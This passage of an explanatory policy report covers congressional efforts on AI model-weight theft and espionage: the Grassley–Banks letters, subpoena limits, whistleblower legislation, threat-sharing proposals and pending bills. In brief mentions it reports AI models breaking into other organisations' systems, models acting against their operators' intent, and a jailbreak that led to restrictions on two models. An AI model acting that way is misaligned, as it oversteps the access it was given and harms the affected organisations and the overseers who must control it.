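If companies had to report every suspicion, the agency receiving the reports would struggle to find the real thefts, because a large company's monitoring can produce thousands of false alarms a day. Companies may also fear the government's reaction, because the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June over a jailbreak. They might be more willing to report confidentially to an agency that can investigate but not regulate.

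The government will sometimes learn of a theft before the developer does. American intelligence might find a stolen model on a Chinese network while its developer still believes the weights are safe. None of the five rules would require anyone to warn the developer.

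## Did the companies reply, and what has followed?

More than six months after the deadline, no reply from any of the nine companies is publicly known. A company could have replied confidentially or in a closed briefing, and Grassley and Banks did not promise to publish the answers.

### Can the senators insist on an answer?

The letters, as Senator Jim Banks's office published them, only request answers, so a company could decline or send back a page of general assurances without breaking any rule. A false answer is riskier than silence because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a congressional committee's investigation, though a company could dispute whether a letter from two senators counts as part of such an investigation. The senators need precise answers, but vague ones are therefore safer for a company.

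To force an answer, a Senate committee would have to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a guide to the new Congress by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the Judiciary Committee chair generally needs a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the senior minority-party member. Grassley therefore couldn't have issued a subpoena alone, but the committee's Republican majority could have voted for one.

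Enforcing a subpoena is harder still. The Senate needs at least 60 votes to take a civil case to court, according to *Trump DOJ's worst nightmare is about to take the Senate gavel*, in which Yemi relays a Bloomberg Law report. The Senate can also refer a refusal to comply to the Justice Department as contempt. Bloomberg Law was considering a refusal by the department itself, where a referral is of little use. A referral would be a more serious threat to an AI company.

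Letters can still get substantial results if a committee follows up. In April 2026, the month of the Grassley–Banks letters, two House committees began investigating American businesses' use of Chinese AI models. They started with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). By November they had reviewed documents and written responses, received briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and published a report. No similar follow-up to the Senate letters is publicly known.

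### Banks turns to the administration

In a letter dated 14 May, Banks asked five senior officials which incidents companies should be "expected or mandated to report" immediately. He did not wait for the companies' answers, which were probably due twelve days later. In April, he and Grassley had asked only what the companies' own policies were.

The recipients included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Banks also asked when companies should have to give the government their models or test results, and what the government needed to know before a model was released. In the text released by his office, he criticised both a laissez-faire approach and heavy-handed rules that would give up America's lead.

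He wrote to Bessent again in August, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and asked how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with undisclosed models. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed an industry self-regulator, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models*.

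Such a body could set security standards for all the leading developers at once, so that none would fall behind by adopting them first. But the companies might end up writing their own rules. Banks also pointed out that a regulator concerned with products on sale might never examine a model that a company uses only internally.

The August letter is also a clue to whether the companies answered the April ones. Ten weeks after the April letters' deadline, Banks asked Bessent how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of undisclosed models. The companies know far more about this than the Treasury does. If they had replied, either Banks wanted an independent view or their answers didn't settle the matter, perhaps because the April questions didn't cover undisclosed models.

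Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days of each letter, which meant by mid-July and early October. It is not publicly known whether either briefing took place.

In both letters, Banks also said the United States should discuss with Beijing only policies that it would want to adopt even if China cheated. In August he suggested undisclosed models as a topic. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues want to go further and negotiate a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). A rule requiring American companies to report stolen weights would pass Banks's test because it doesn't depend on China.

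### Grassley's whistleblower bill

Grassley's main effort in this area predates the letters. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The bill would ban retaliation against workers who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, says workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. A worker who was punished for doing so could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay.

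The words "security vulnerabilities" matter most for espionage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. But a company that hides a theft of weights from federal officials usually breaks no American law. An employee who told the FBI about the theft might therefore not be reporting a violation by the employer, and could be fired without a legal remedy. Protection for people who report vulnerabilities should avoid that problem, because it doesn't depend on the security flaw being illegal.

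Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo warning OpenAI's board about foreign spies seems to be the kind of report the bill is meant to protect. Sayidali and colleagues describe another case from 2024, in which the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Grassley wrote to OpenAI the same year about its agreements with employees.

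A ban on retaliation helps workers only if they can show that retaliation happened. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove the real reason for their dismissal, and they want Congress to strengthen the current proposals.

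Companies could reasonably worry about workers sending warnings to Congress. A worker's description of an unfixed flaw would be valuable to a Chinese spy, and a congressional office may be less able than the Justice Department to protect it.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Legisletter's page, updated in June 2026, showed no action since the referral. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, Grassley will have to reintroduce it. The bill might do better under the Democrats, because Schatz, an original sponsor, is likely to become majority whip and round up votes for the party.

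### What help would be useful?

In question 9, the senators asked what the companies needed from the government. The government's most direct offer so far is help with security and staff vetting, made in the June presidential memorandum.

Before the senators wrote, Congress had already used the defence authorisation act for 2026 to order the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI. The framework applies only to defence contractors, and even a contractor might be able to keep its strongest undisclosed model out of it if the Pentagon wasn't buying that model. Extending the rules to every leading developer would require a new law, or a government purchase large enough that they all wanted to take part.

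**Shared warnings** are the least disputed proposal. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee a week before the letters, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recommended sharing intelligence about threats and helping companies watch for misuse of their models, because both would help against more than distillation. Mahmood also wants information to flow both ways between companies and the national security agencies.

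A company that caught a job applicant using a false identity could then warn the other eight, and an agency could tell all nine whether it recognised the person. The head of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity centre, similarly told Defense One (2026) that counterintelligence could no longer be left to government alone.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre where AI companies and the government could exchange such warnings. In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the cybersecurity agency CISA to set it up. Even with a centre, agencies couldn't easily share classified warnings with staff who lack clearance, and companies might hold back the incidents that embarrass them most.

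OpenAI has asked for narrower cooperation. Mahmood quotes it as saying that government must work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". Toner warned that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from other threats. She also told the committee that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that governments and the public need to understand AI's risks.

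**Federal security requirements** would go further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require everyone who develops, hosts, builds products on or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. OpenAI drew partly on its own failure in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also wants outside bodies to hold every leading developer to common standards.

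OpenAI's request has the same weakness as question 3, because "secure" means little without a named attacker. A law that required protection at a particular RAND level would be easier to test but more expensive, and companies might fight it harder. OpenAI's proposal spreads the duty widely, which makes sense for ordinary hacking, but the theft of a leading model's weights is mostly a problem for a few developers and the cloud companies that store the files.

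At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, opponents argued that the government should use the laws it has. Republican Eric Burlison asked where existing laws fell short, and warned that a regulation that took two or three years to write might be out of date by the time it took effect (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, said regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission could already act against deceptive companies.

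The answer to Burlison's question is fairly clear for model theft. Existing law punishes the thief, as the Ding case showed, but does not require the developer to protect its weights to any particular standard or to tell a federal security agency when it loses them. A rule about reporting would also take longer to become outdated than one about technology, because it wouldn't have to specify a kind of model or attack.

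### What the House chairmen recommend

The House committees' report of 20 November offers another set of answers, although it is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and a "bill of materials" showing which models a product contains, but neither of these would do much to stop theft.

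The report published by the House Homeland Security Committee has five groups of recommendations. The longest and most relevant is about sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Another would penalise those who illicitly extract models' abilities. In the spring, Toner and Mahmood had also asked for threat information to be shared.

The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, which Banks supports. Chinese developers could download those models too, so the plan is hard to reconcile with the senators' concern about weights reaching China. It makes sense only for models that the government would be willing to let China have.

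In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that comparison is right, perfect protection of Mythos Preview's weights would have kept this ability out of Chinese hands for about five months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix software flaws, so help for defenders should accompany help with guarding weights.

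### Bills before Congress

No bill has a clear path to a vote. In September the Senate had three competing proposals and no timetable for any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The three were Kennedy's planned bill, Hawley's bill on AI safety, and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). None of these proposals is mainly about espionage.

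A House proposal comes closer to addressing the senators' questions. In November, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, disclose how they use AI to automate research, and set up channels for working with the government on security. Violations would carry civil penalties. The act would make voluntary promises enforceable, but a company that had promised little about spies would still have few obligations to guard against them unless the final text set a minimum.

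At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, asked Congress to require companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators. Such a rule could make theft reportable, depending on how lawmakers defined "serious".

Companies also face different rules in different states, and OpenAI wants them harmonised. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Losing the state reporting rules would make little difference to the government on espionage, since neither state requires companies to report a theft that has caused no known injury. But if Congress replaced those rules with an equally narrow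 federal law, the gap would remain and might be harder to close.

### What changes in January?

Grassley will lose the Judiciary chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Sheldon Whitehouse, a former federal prosecutor, is expected to replace him. According to Yemi, Whitehouse plans to focus on the Trump administration's changes to the Justice Department, so Chinese espionage at AI companies is unlikely to be his first priority.

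Under the committee's current rules, Whitehouse could win a subpoena vote without Republican support. Grassley and Banks could still write to the companies, but they would need Democratic votes to compel an answer. Jenner & Block notes that each committee can change its rules when the new Congress begins.

Grassley might have given up the chair anyway. In July, Republican Mike Lee said the chairmanship would be very hard to turn down if his party kept the Senate (Sivak (2026), in *Mike Lee says Judiciary chairmanship ‘hard to turn down’*). Lee was among the senators who wanted to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. If he becomes the committee's senior Republican, he may care more about questions 5 and 6, on PRC nationals, than about the rest.

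New laws will still need support from both parties. Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote, so with 54 seats the Democrats would need six Republican votes. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed.

Finding six Republicans is possible. Hawley and Kennedy have their own bills, and Banks has asked about mandatory reporting. Mike Rounds, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined Cantwell in asking the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*). In the House, seven of the 26 founding members of a new AI safety caucus are Republicans (Smalley, 2026,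 *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But these Republicans may want different things, so their interest in AI safety may not lead them to agree on a bill.

The House Oversight Committee is the committee most likely to compel answers. K&L Gates says the committee's chair only has to consult the ranking member before turning a voluntary request into a subpoena. Robert Garcia, the Democrat expected to become chair, is likely to focus on corruption and the cost of living. But at the December hearing, Democrats on the committee promised to investigate AI companies after the attacks by their models. Maxwell Frost said the companies must be responsible for "securing the systems they operate".

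Such an investigation would begin with the subject of question 8, models that act against their operators' intent, rather than with Chinese espionage. It could still cover the subjects of questions 1, 3 and 4, because investigators would want to know who had access to a model, who was monitoring it and what its controls could withstand. A company that never answered Grassley and Banks might have to answer some of the same questions under subpoena.
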